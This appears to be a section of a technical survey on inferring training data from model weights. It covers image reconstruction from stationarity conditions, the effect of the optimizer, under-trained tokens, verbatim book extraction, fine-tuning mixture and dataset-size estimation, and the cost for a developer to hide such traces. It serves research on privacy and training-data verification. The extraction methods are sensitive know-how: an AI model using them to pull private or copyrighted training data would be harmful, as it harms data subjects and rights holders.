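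Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to transfer learning, in which a developer trains a small classifier on the output vectors of a large pretrained network. The classifier's weights constrain these vectors, so an attacker needs a further step to turn them back into images. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) used the same theory for the easier problem of testing whether a given example was in the training set. It is easier because if an investigator puts a complete declared dataset into the stationarity condition, only the multipliers remain unknown, and the condition is linear in them.

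Networks designed to ignore symmetries are harder to attack. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers that give the same answer for an image and its mirror image, or for rotated copies. All versions of an image then have the same gradient, so swapping one for another leaves the equation unchanged. An attacker could accept any version, but the search tended to end near the average of all of them, which is a blur. More symmetries or more training images made the results worse. Elbaz and colleagues partly solved the problem by generating the candidates with an untrained convolutional network, which favors natural-looking images. For 50 digits and left-right reflections, this reduced a dissimilarity score from 0.464 to 0.285. They describe these results as preliminary.

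### How the optimizer changes the equation

All of these methods assume that the network learned by some form of gradient descent. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) derives the corresponding conditions for Muon and Adam. It builds on earlier proofs that, in idealized settings, SGD favors solutions where the ordinary norm of the weights is small, Muon favors those where the largest singular value of the weight matrices is small, and Adam favors those where the largest single weight is small.

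Let $r$ stand for the weighted sum of gradients, $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta; x_i)$. The table shows what each optimizer requires of $r$. The last column applies the rule to a network whose only weights are the matrix $A$ from the first section, with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$:

| Optimizer | Condition on $r$ | Allowed values of $r$ for $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | A positive multiple of the weights | $c\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ |
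| Muon | Built only from each matrix's strongest singular directions | $c\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| Adam | Zero except at the largest weights, where the signs must match | $\begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ 0 & b \end{pmatrix}$ |

Here $c$ is any positive number, and $a$ and $b$ are any nonnegative numbers that aren't both zero. If the upper-right entry of $A$ were 1.1 instead of 1, the conditions for SGD and Muon would change, but Adam's would stay the same.

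Habani and colleagues measure this difference by counting how many continuous quantities in the weights the required $r$ depends on. For SGD the count is one less than the number of weights, because $r$ has to match the direction of the entire weight vector. For Muon, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix contributes 1,998 if it has a single largest singular value and 499,500 if all its singular values are equal. Muon tends to make the largest singular values equal, so the actual count may be well above 1,998. For Adam the count is zero, because the condition depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs.

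Adam's condition is also weak because keeping the largest weight small tends to push many weights up to the same maximum size, and at those weights the condition restricts only the sign of $r$ and gives no equation. Habani and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption about the solution, that at most one equation per margin example remains. If all 500 digits in the earlier example were on the margin, there would be at most 500 equations for 392,500 unknowns.

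This doesn't prove that training with Adam protects the training data. The weights also affect the gradients inside $r$, so they can still carry information that the count leaves out. The proof covers only attacks based on stationarity, and it assumes that Adam's constant $\epsilon$ is negligible. When $\epsilon$ dominates the denominator, Adam behaves much like gradient descent. The study also didn't test AdamW, whose weight decay leads to a different balance.

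### Scores for SGD, Muon and Adam

Habani and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, each trained on 500 images. For two-class problems with SGD, they used the networks that Haim and colleagues had trained for a million steps. The Adam and Muon networks, which Habani and colleagues trained themselves, reached a training loss of about $10^{-7}$ within 10,000 steps. The two-class networks were about equally accurate on new images. On CIFAR-10, for example, the SGD network was right 77% of the time and the Adam and Muon networks 79%.

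They matched each training image with a different candidate and averaged the SSIM of the best 30 pairs. Without any penalty on the candidates' appearance, the scores were:

| Task | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Only Muon's averages are above 0.4, the level at which Habani and colleagues consider a copy recognizable. They repeated the attack with five combinations of penalties that favor valid pixel values, smooth images or dark backgrounds, and Muon scored highest every time. On MNIST, using all the penalties raised Muon's score by 0.23 and Adam's by only 0.02. On two-class CIFAR-10, using all the penalties raised Adam's score from 0.14 to 0.24. Habani and colleagues think this happened because smooth candidates look more like photographs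 in general, not because the attack had found particular photographs.

Muon's lead over SGD is surprising if only the equations matter, since SGD's condition depends on far more of the weights. Habani and colleagues explain it by speed. The conditions hold only in the limit of long training, and Muon approaches its limit much sooner. If so, SGD should catch up when trained for longer. They checked this on two-class CIFAR-10 with networks that, they report, all reached a loss below $10^{-8}$, this time penalizing invalid pixel values:

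| Training images | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

With 100 images, SGD nearly catches up. The large gap at 500 images is less certain because all three scores in that row are identical to those from the main experiment, so the row may describe the original SGD network rather than one trained for longer. The small gaps in other networks trained on 500 images support this suspicion. With hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 100 neurons, SGD scored 0.417 and Muon 0.423. With a further layer of 50 neurons, they scored 0.39 and 0.42. Muon's advantage over a fully trained SGD network may therefore be small even at 500 images. Adam scored less than half the best score in all these comparisons.

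The result for the narrowest network is consistent with the counting argument. This CIFAR-10 classifier has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 317,000 weights, while 500 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. There are therefore more unknown pixel values than equations from the weights, and no optimizer scored above 0.19.

The "Muon" networks were also hybrids, in which Muon trained only the matrix between the two hidden layers and SGD trained the first and last layers, as is common in practice. The attack therefore used SGD's condition for the first layer, whose gradients contain the training images most directly. Muon's high scores may come as much from bringing that layer closer to its limit as from the information in Muon's own condition. Training all the layers with Muon would help separate the two explanations.

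### Other datasets that satisfy the same equation

The most serious objection is that the equation has many wrong solutions. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025), a paper for ICLR 2026, proves that the ambiguity in the linear example also exists in ReLU networks. Refael and Lindenbaum, who co-wrote it, also worked on the optimizer comparison.

Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within any region where the same neurons stay active. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta; x)$ then changes in a straight line as $x$ moves through the region. Suppose two examples have the same label and activate the same neurons, with multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. An attacker can replace them with the single point

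$$\frac{\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

and give it the multiplier $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, which leaves the sum of gradients unchanged. In reverse, one example can split into two that lie on either side of it, provided that both stay in the same region. Since a region usually extends at least slightly in every direction, there are infinitely many solutions, though many of them may be almost identical to the true data.

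Refael and colleagues also show when the wrong solutions can be far from the real training examples. In a network with one hidden layer, the first-layer weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, so a direction perpendicular to every example has no effect on the network's output. If such a direction exists, the examples can be split along it by any distance, and the resulting points still satisfy the equation and lie on the margin. This situation is common, since 500 images can't span a space of 784 pixels, let alone the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. For data that nearly lie in a lower-dimensional space, Refael and colleagues prove that the permitted split grows as the data get closer to that space.

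They also tested whether a search would find such wrong solutions. They trained a network with one hidden layer on 500 random points in 784 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin, and then ran the attack with candidates that started at various distances from the origin. All the searches reached similar objective values, between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were further from the true ones when the starting distance was further from 1. An attacker who looked only at the objective couldn't have told a good result from a bad one. However, the proofs concern exact solutions, for which the objective is zero, so these searches may have stopped at points the proofs don't cover.

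A second experiment used CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values were all shifted higher than an attacker would expect. The attack recovered only vague features of a few images when the shift was 0.5, and it failed completely when the shift was 5. Refael and colleagues suggest that a developer could protect training data by adding a secret shift.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they didn't train a new network on the shifted images. They took a network from Haim and colleagues and changed each first-layer neuron's bias from $b$ to $b - w \cdot u$, where $u$ is the shift, so that the outputs for the shifted images matched the old ones. This change preserves the outputs but not, in general, the stationarity condition. With the same multipliers, the condition would require the neuron to have weights $w + bu$ and bias $b$. The true shifted images therefore probably didn't satisfy the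 condition, which the attack relies on, and the attack might have failed even with a good starting point.

### What counts as having no prior

These results conflict less with the successful recoveries than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers use "prior" differently. Haim and colleagues, and Habani and colleagues, treat an attack as having no prior if it doesn't penalize candidates based on their appearance. Refael and colleagues also count choosing a suitable starting scale as prior knowledge.

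By that stricter standard, the scores Habani and colleagues got without a penalty did rely on a prior. They used random search to choose the starting scale, the search's learning rate and a smoothing setting, keeping the values that gave results most similar to the true training images. An attacker couldn't do this without already having those images, so the scores show that a well-tuned search can recover real images from the weights, but not that an attacker could tune it. The comparison between optimizers is less affected, since all three attacks had the same kind of help and Adam's still did badly.

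The points on a circle are a better counterexample to the claim that nothing leaks without a prior. They span both dimensions of the plane, so the theorem about unlimited splits doesn't apply, and the search recovered every point without a penalty. But a plane is much easier to search than a space with thousands of dimensions.

Refael and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could infer the missing knowledge from the model itself. Their equations suggest a partial way. If the first-layer weights are sums of training examples, the space spanned by those weights shows where the examples lie. An attacker who searched only within that space would rule out the unlimited splits, because these all move examples out of it. The smaller splits inside the space would remain possible.

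*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) proves a result that also favors the attacker, for simpler models that pass inputs through fixed random features and train only the final layer. When the weights far outnumber the unknown input values, any dataset whose features span those of the training data must be close to the real data. This supports the intuition behind counting equations. But the attacker has to know the whole space spanned by the training examples' features, and one trained model provides only a single vector in that space. The proof also covers only inputs of a fixed length, the kind of knowledge that Refael and colleagues count as a prior.

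The two sides disagree more directly about longer training. Refael and colleagues conclude that better-converged networks are less vulnerable, because their bound on how far examples can split grows as the network approaches the limit. Haim and colleagues observed better copies after more training, and the optimizer comparison supports their finding. Both effects could be real, since longer training makes the true images satisfy the equation more accurately but does the same for more distant alternatives. The improved fit of the true images seems to have mattered more in the published experiments, although the researchers tuned those searches using the true images or restricted them to valid pixel values.

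### Small networks, small datasets

The successful attacks on images have all been small. Haim and colleagues used at most 1,000 training images and found that recovery became harder as the number increased. They also found convolutional networks harder to attack, although the theory covers them. One search for 1,000 candidates took about half an hour on a data-center GPU, so 100 searches would take about two days. The computation for each step grows with the number of candidates, and each candidate requires a gradient over all the weights.

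Even a completely successful reconstruction would recover only part of the training data, because examples far from the boundary have a multiplier of zero. The recovered examples would be the hardest to classify, which may include unusual medical records or mislabeled images, so they wouldn't be a representative sample. An investigator couldn't conclude that the developer had left an example out of the training set because the reconstruction didn't recover it.

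Large language models differ from these classifiers in almost every relevant way. Their developers usually stop training long before the model predicts every token correctly, the networks contain connections that skip layers, and the usual optimizers are AdamW and Muon with weight decay. An attacker would also have too few equations, because the training tokens far outnumber the weights. Attacks on language models instead exploit their ability to generate text. Reconstruction from stationarity is a more realistic threat to a small classifier, such as one that a hospital trains for a long time on a few hundred private records and then releases.

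## What language-model weights reveal about their training data

Solving equations won't recover a language model's training text, so investigators look for narrower evidence. They examine the tokens the model was barely trained on, the passages it can reproduce verbatim, and the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model (the pretrained model before fine-tuning). Unlike the tests for training order, these methods don't require the training transcript.

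Evidence from a model's weights might show that a developer used a particular document, a particular kind of data, or a certain amount of data. These claims are easy to confuse. A model that knows a lot of case law must have trained on legal text of some kind, but not necessarily on any particular judgment.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Base model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual token embeddings | Kind: certain words or phrases were common, rare or absent | No |
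| Long passages reproduced word for word | Document: this passage was in the training data | No |
| Domain mixture estimated from fine-tuning changes | Kind: the proportions of several listed types of data | Yes |
| Public documents that fit the fine-tuning changes | Kind, loosely: data with a similar effect | Yes |
| Size and spectrum of the fine-tuning changes | Amount: roughly how many examples | Yes, to train models for comparison |

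### Tokens that hardly appeared in training

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model's embedding table holds one vector for each token. Developers usually build the tokenizer before training the model, by repeatedly merging pieces that often occur next to each other in a sample of text. If the sample differs from the data the model later trains on, some tokens hardly ever appear in training. The most famous of these is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which can make some models behave strangely.

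Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, find these tokens from the embeddings. A token's input vector receives a gradient only when the token appears in the batch. On every other step, only weight decay (and, briefly, leftover momentum) can change it. If a token never appears and weight decay $\lambda$ applies to the whole table, its vector after $T$ steps is

$$w_T = w_0 \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t\lambda) \approx w_0\, e^{-\lambda(\eta_1 + \dots + \eta_T)},$$

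where $w_0$ is the starting vector and $\eta_t$ the learning rate. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, only 5% of the vector's length remains after 100,000 steps. Land and Bartolo therefore treat the tokens with the shortest input vectors as the main suspects.

Whether a short embedding vector indicates an unused token depends on how the developer applied weight decay. OLMo 1.7's training applied weight decay to the embeddings, and its unused tokens have vectors close to zero. The first version of OLMo didn't use weight decay, so short vectors were not a reliable sign of unused tokens. In Pythia, weight decay affects only the weights that a step uses, so unused tokens have vectors that are short but not near zero. For tokens that nobody would expect in the training data, such as reserved placeholders, vector length is therefore also evidence about weight decay.

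Some models use the same table of token vectors for both input and output, which requires a different test. The model scores every token in the vocabulary, and each training step lowers the scores of tokens that were not the right answer. An unused token is never the right answer, so training pushes the vectors of all unused tokens in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of some known unused tokens, then look for other vectors that point the same way.

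Neither measure gives a natural cutoff, so the researchers took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and asked the model to repeat each one. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. They then checked the method on OLMo 1.7, whose training data is published. The measures correlated strongly with how often each token appeared in that data, from the rarest tokens to the most common. When the researchers ran the repetition test on nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens as under-trained, 175 of which were among the most suspicious 2%.

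Under-trained tokens turned up in every model that Land and Bartolo tested, and typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. These are some of their counts:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the Pile, like the model | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia, about 7 billion weights | Same as GPT-NeoX, and also trained on the Pile | 14 of 993 |
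| OLMo 1.7 7B | Same as GPT-NeoX, but trained on other data | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | Same as GPT-2, but trained on other data | 200 of 999 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | An OpenAI tokenizer with many added tokens | 2,450 of 2,966 |

Pythia and OLMo share a vocabulary, so the difference between their counts suggests that OLMo's training data resembled the tokenizer's data less closely. An investigator could have inferred this without seeing either dataset. But the count is an imperfect measure of the data. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share a tokenizer, yet Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had only 800.

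A tokenizer's training data can differ from the model's. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, published the text used to train their tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens to single documents. One was a file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect, which had put Swiss German words into the vocabulary. These tokens prove that the file influenced the tokenizer, but their embeddings show that they rarely appeared in the model's training data.

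### What the gpt-oss embeddings suggest about OpenAI's data

In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two language models called gpt-oss but said little about their training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the data as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The model card, *gpt-oss*, gives the amount as trillions of tokens and the vocabulary size as 201,088 tokens. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examines the models' embeddings for more information about the data.

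About 936 tokens had vectors with a length of around 2, far shorter than the rest. Almost all were reserved tokens or single bytes, so they reveal little about the training text. Finke suggests that the spread of their lengths could be used to estimate the spread of the starting values, and their average length to estimate the number of training steps if the learning rate were known. But weight decay shrinks both by the same factor. If the starting values were random numbers with standard deviation $s$, and decay multiplied them by $c$, then the average length in $d$ dimensions is about $cs\sqrt d$ and the spread of the lengths is about $cs/\sqrt2$. Both depend only on the product $cs$, so an investigator would need to know $s$ from another source. If OpenAI didn't apply weight decay to the embeddings, the length of 2 is the starting length and contains no information about the number of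 steps. One reader of the post objected that Finke's argument also assumes separate input and output tables, which anyone with the weights can check.

The longest vectors are harder to interpret. Among English tokens, they belonged to very common words and to words typical of reasoning about code. Finke suggests that training on coding problems may have come last, or that tokens used in reasoning may receive unusually large updates. The lengths don't favor either explanation, and they are affected by many other things.

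Among tokens that weren't plain English characters, many of the longest vectors belonged to Chinese phrases from spam, gambling and pornography sites. This is odd, since the vectors of rare tokens were short in OLMo. One possible explanation is that the optimizer divides each update by the size of recent gradients, as AdamW does. Those gradients are close to zero for a rare token, so each appearance can move its vector by several times the learning rate. If the token always appears in nearly identical spam, the moves add up in one direction.

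Asking a model to translate a token is a more convincing test than measuring the length of the token's vector. A token reaches the model as a number, without its spelling, so the model can translate it reliably only if training has taught it something about that token. Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked several OpenAI models, four times each, to translate them and name the language. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. The OpenAI models recognized some tokens, including a phrase about watching pornography for free, but consistently failed on many others. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as the open-weights model, so the open weights helped Finke choose questions for GPT-5 even though its own weights are secret.

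This is good evidence that the recognized phrases appeared somewhere in training, but not that OpenAI trained on pages from pornography sites. The same phrases appear in content moderators' spam blocklists, some of which are on GitHub. Finke found a rank correlation of 0.448 between the number of GitHub search results for a phrase and how often the models recognized it. As he acknowledges, phrases that are common on GitHub may also be common across the internet, so the correlation is only weak evidence of the source. A model's failure to recognize a phrase is also weak evidence that the phrase was absent from training, because the model may not learn what a phrase means from a few appearances.

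### Passages a model can recite

A model's ability to reproduce long passages from a document is the strongest evidence that its developer used that document. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability for 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used. Earlier studies mostly reported averages over large datasets, but courts usually judge copyright infringement one work at a time.

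Their procedure splits a passage of 100 tokens into two halves. It then calculates the probability that a model given the first half would continue with exactly the second:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens}).$$

One pass through the model gives all 50 probabilities, so the investigator doesn't have to generate any text. The calculation assumes the model always picks from its 40 most likely tokens. Cooper and colleagues then move 10 characters along and repeat the calculation until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping passages. They count a passage as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%, which means the model would produce the exact continuation at least once in 1,000 attempts on average.

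Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. Cooper and colleagues gave the model only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, chose each next token by a fixed rule, and got a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

A model is unlikely to reach the threshold without having seen the passage. A probability of 0.1% over 50 tokens requires a typical probability of 87% for each correct token. A model that gave each one a probability of 1 in 20, which is typical of Pythia on general web text, would produce the whole continuation with a probability of about $10^{-65}$. Even at 1 in 2 per token, the probability would be only about $10^{-15}$. Lucky guesses can't affect the result, because the investigator calculates the probability directly instead of sampling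 continuations.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the text was predictable. A model might correctly continue a numbered list, a standard license or a repeated chorus without having seen that particular document. This is more likely when the continuation is short. Over ten tokens, the same 0.1% threshold requires a typical probability of only 50% per token, which helps explain how OLMo 2 reproduced ten-token Wikipedia endings it had not trained on. As with questions about the news, an investigator can check for predictability with an older model.

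Extraction also doesn't identify the source of the training text. Reviews and collections of quotations reproduce famous passages, so a few extracted paragraphs don't show that the developer trained on the whole book. A nearly complete copy is much stronger evidence, though it doesn't show whether the text came from Books3 or another source.

Failing to extract a book from a model is poor evidence that the developer didn't train on it. Several developers trained on Books3, yet most models couldn't reproduce most of its books. The threshold also excludes some passages that a model has partly memorized. Cooper and colleagues mention later work in which it was often possible to extract near copies of passages with probabilities close to 0.1% in a single attempt. They tested only models that continue text, because models trained for conversation tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing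 it.

### Subtracting the base model

Fine-tuning starts from a finished set of weights, so an investigator who has both models can isolate most of its effect by subtraction. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights and $\theta_f$ the fine-tuned model's. Under SGD with a constant learning rate $\eta$ and no weight decay,

$$\theta_f - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla L_t(\theta_{t-1}),$$

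where $L_t$ is the loss on the batch at step $t$ and $\theta_{t-1}$ the weights before that step. Whatever pretraining contributed is in $\theta_0$ and cancels out. The remainder is a sum of gradients on the fine-tuning data.

Suppose a toy model has two weights. Each sports article moves them by $(0.01, 0)$ and each business article by $(0, 0.01)$. If training changes the weights by $(30, 10)$ in total, the model was trained on 3,000 sports articles and 1,000 business articles. Some of these may be repeats, because 1,500 sports articles and 500 business articles used twice each would produce the same change. In a real model, the movements from different articles overlap, and they usually shrink as the model learns.

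In practice, subtracting the base weights does not fully isolate the effect of the fine-tuning data. The gradients also depend on pretraining, so the same example changes different base models in different ways. Weight decay removes a fraction of the base weights, though this fraction is tiny in a short fine-tune at a low learning rate. Adam and AdamW rescale each gradient before adding it, so the difference is no longer a simple sum of gradients. The investigator also needs the weights from which the fine-tuning started. If the developer fine-tuned in two stages and released only the pretrained and final models, the difference combines the effects of both stages.

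### Estimating a mixture of domains

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference to estimate what share of the fine-tuning data came from each of several domains. The investigator needs the two models, a list of the possible domains and some labeled examples from each, but not the developer's actual fine-tuning set.

The method compares how each example would move the model with how the model actually moved. If $g$ is the gradient on an example and $v$ is the direction from the current weights to the fine-tuned ones, the example's score is

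$$m = \frac{-g \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

If $v = (3,4)$, an example that would move the weights by $(2,1)$ scores $10/5 = 2$, while one that would move them by $(-1,1)$ scores $1/5 = 0.2$. Examples from domains that dominated the fine-tuning should score higher on average.

Gradients change during training, and developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints. Huang and colleagues therefore create 15 artificial checkpoints by blending the two models in different proportions, and score every example at each checkpoint. They average the scores by domain to get a table with one row per domain and one column per checkpoint. A fixed formula can then estimate each domain's share of the training data from this table. Alternatively, the investigator can fine-tune the base model on many known mixtures and train a small neural network to predict a mixture from its table.

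Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2-Small, two small language models. They used four labeled collections of text and treated each label as a domain, such as the four topics in a set of news articles or the five ratings in a set of reviews. For each collection, they fine-tuned both models on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples. They measured the average gap between the estimated and true share of a domain, so an error of 0.05 means 5 percentage points:

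| Method | BERT | GPT-2-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Equal share for every domain | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The WARP rows use the blending method with the lowest average error in each case. Membership inference, the main competing method, measures how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on each labeled example, uses that drop to identify the examples that look like training data, and counts them by domain.

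WARP's best average errors are 27% and 26% lower than those of membership inference. The paper's text gives 35% and 30%, which don't match its table of results. But membership inference did better in four of the eight combinations of model and collection. On GPT-2's hardest task, with ten domains, WARP's error was 0.063, only slightly lower than the 0.069 from assuming equal shares. The fixed formula was less accurate than membership inference on BERT. In a separate test on GPT-2 models trained for longer, it was slightly worse than assuming equal shares.

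The artificial checkpoints worked better than real ones saved during fine-tuning. With real checkpoints, the trained network's error was 0.074 on BERT and 0.121 on GPT-2. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training follows a noisier path, which makes the pattern harder to learn. If so, an investigator doesn't need the developer's intermediate checkpoints, at least for models this small.

Using labels as domains may make the task easier than it would be in practice. A classifier trained mostly on sports articles learns to predict "sports" more often, so WARP may partly detect how common each label was. Estimating the shares of web text, code and scientific papers in a language model's data could be harder. The list of domains also has to be complete, because the estimated shares always add up to 100%. If a developer used medical records and the investigator didn't list them, WARP would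 attribute their share to other domains. To get the best results, the investigator has to fine-tune dozens of models much as the developer did. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method works on large language models, which often go through several kinds of fine-tuning.

### Finding public documents that fit

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) uses the same difference to search a pool of public text for documents that could stand in for the fine-tuning data. Its method, SELECT, also compares gradients with the direction of fine-tuning at artificial checkpoints. To save computation, it uses only the last layer's gradients and compresses them. When the model is a classifier, the fine-tuned model labels each document.

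Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores works badly because those documents tend to be alike. SELECT instead adds one document at a time, each time searching for the one that brings the combined gradient closest to the direction of fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues then train the base model on the selected documents and test its performance.

In their main classification tests, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights on 10,000 examples, then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. None of the passages came from the original fine-tuning data:

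| Task | Random selection | SELECT | True fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The fine-tuned model labeled both SELECT's passages and the randomly selected ones. Its labels help both methods because they transfer some of what the model learned from the real data, so the labels alone don't explain SELECT's advantage.

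Morris and colleagues also tested SELECT on Llama 3.2 models that they had fine-tuned to predict web text. Training on 1,000 documents chosen by SELECT gave the 3-billion-weight model a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random documents and 2.01 for the real data. For the 1-billion-weight model, SELECT's documents gave a perplexity of 2.61, but choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 2.63.

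These results show that SELECT can find useful training data, which is different from finding the data the developer used. Morris and colleagues also measured how far the selected datasets were from the true ones, based on the meanings of their sentences. For the news classifier, this distance was 1.11 with random selection, 1.07 with SELECT, and 0.685 with only true documents. In the Llama tests, SELECT barely changed the distance. Wikipedia passages can teach a model to sort news by topic, so they may have a similar effect to news articles without resembling them.

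To test whether SELECT can find true fine-tuning documents, Morris and colleagues varied their share of the pool from about 10% to about 90%. As the share rose, the selected data became more similar to the true data, and models trained on it became more accurate. But a random selection would also have included more true documents. A better test would be to count the true documents SELECT chose and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

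SELECT might be better at identifying the kind of data. Morris and colleagues tried pools from seven sources, and for each task, the pool from the same source as the true data gave the best results. For film reviews, the matching pool gave 75.6% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for reviews from another site. The margin was small for the other two tasks. On encyclopedia topics, the matching pool reached 60.3% and the Wikipedia passages 59.4%. An investigator would also need a way to compare pools without the developer's test data, perhaps by checking how often the new model agrees with the released one.

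The optimizer affects how well SELECT works. When Morris and colleagues trained the original Llama model with SGD, the documents they selected led to perplexities of 1.97 to 2.12. The range was 2.15 to 2.38 with Adam and 2.44 to 2.73 with AdamW. This fits the equation above, in which the difference in weights is a plain sum of gradients only for SGD without weight decay. Morris and colleagues suspect that AdamW did worst because weight decay removes some of the signal.

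### Counting the fine-tuning examples

The size of the change in the weights can also reveal roughly how many examples a developer used. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, studied this in Stable Diffusion, a family of models that generate images from text. They used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that is also common for language models. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

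$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 1,000 × 1,000 and the thin matrices have a width of 32, LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of a million. Developers often release $B$ and $A$ separately from the base model, so the investigator has the difference without subtracting anything.

The norm of $BA$ was larger when Salama and colleagues fine-tuned on fewer images. They suggest this happens because models overfit small datasets faster. All their runs used the same training settings, so a model with a single image saw it many times, and the updates probably moved the weights in a consistent direction. With more images, some of the updates would cancel out.

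Their method, DSiRe, uses the singular values of each layer's change. For every layer, it finds the most similar layer among reference models trained on known numbers of images, and takes that number as the layer's vote. The most common vote wins. They built the references from 15 sets of images and tested the method on models trained on 35 others:

| Possible numbers of images | Correct, norms only | Correct, DSiRe | Average error, DSiRe |
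|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 65% | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 85% | 86% | 1.5 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 87% | 92% | 42 images |

Guessing would be right 17% to 20% of the time. The full set of singular values helps most in the widest range, while elsewhere the norm alone is almost as informative. DSiRe needs few reference models, and in the middle range, those built from a single set of images were enough for about 80% accuracy.

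The average errors are small partly because DSiRe could choose only from a limited set of dataset sizes. In the middle range, it could never output 25, and any model it classified correctly counted as having zero error. A realistic test would use models trained on numbers of images that don't appear among the references.

The investigator also has to know much about how the developer fine-tuned the model. A higher learning rate or a longer run would probably increase the norm, so DSiRe might classify a long run on 50 images as a shorter run on 10. Salama and colleagues tested it on runs of 300 to 1,400 steps and got accuracies of 78% to 87%, but they don't report testing models whose run length differed from that of the references. When they added random mirroring, a common form of data augmentation, during fine-tuning, accuracy in the middle range fell from 86% to 60%. Mirroring also makes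 the correct count less clear, because a mirrored image is a new input to the model but doesn't add a photograph to the dataset.

*Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, a later version by the same researchers, reports that DSiRe also works with other types of data, architectures and fine-tuning methods, and provides a collection of more than 3,600 fine-tuned models. Applying it to a language model would also require deciding what to count, because 1,000 short questions contain far less text than 1,000 long documents. Salama and colleagues suggest estimating the size of pretraining datasets as a future use. That would be much harder, because each reference model would require a full pretraining run, and the only earlier weights to subtract would be the random starting weights, which developers rarely release.

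## Which traces an evader could remove, and at what cost

Most models in these experiments belonged to people who had no reason to hide how they trained them. A verifier who suspects evasion also has to ask how hard it would be to remove or fake each trace.

### Three orders of cost

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for a training run at $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per weight to compute the outputs and four to compute the gradient. For a model with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens, that is

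$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (4\times10^{12}) \approx 1.7\times10^{23}.$$

Further training on 1% as many tokens, or 40 billion, takes $1.7\times10^{21}$. The times below assume that each GPU sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second:

| Cost class | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that need no training | About $10^{10}$ to rescale every weight | Seconds on one machine |
| Limited further training | Up to about $1.7\times10^{21}$ | Up to 70 minutes on 1,000 GPUs |
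| Training a new model | About $1.7\times10^{23}$ | 5 days on 1,000 GPUs |

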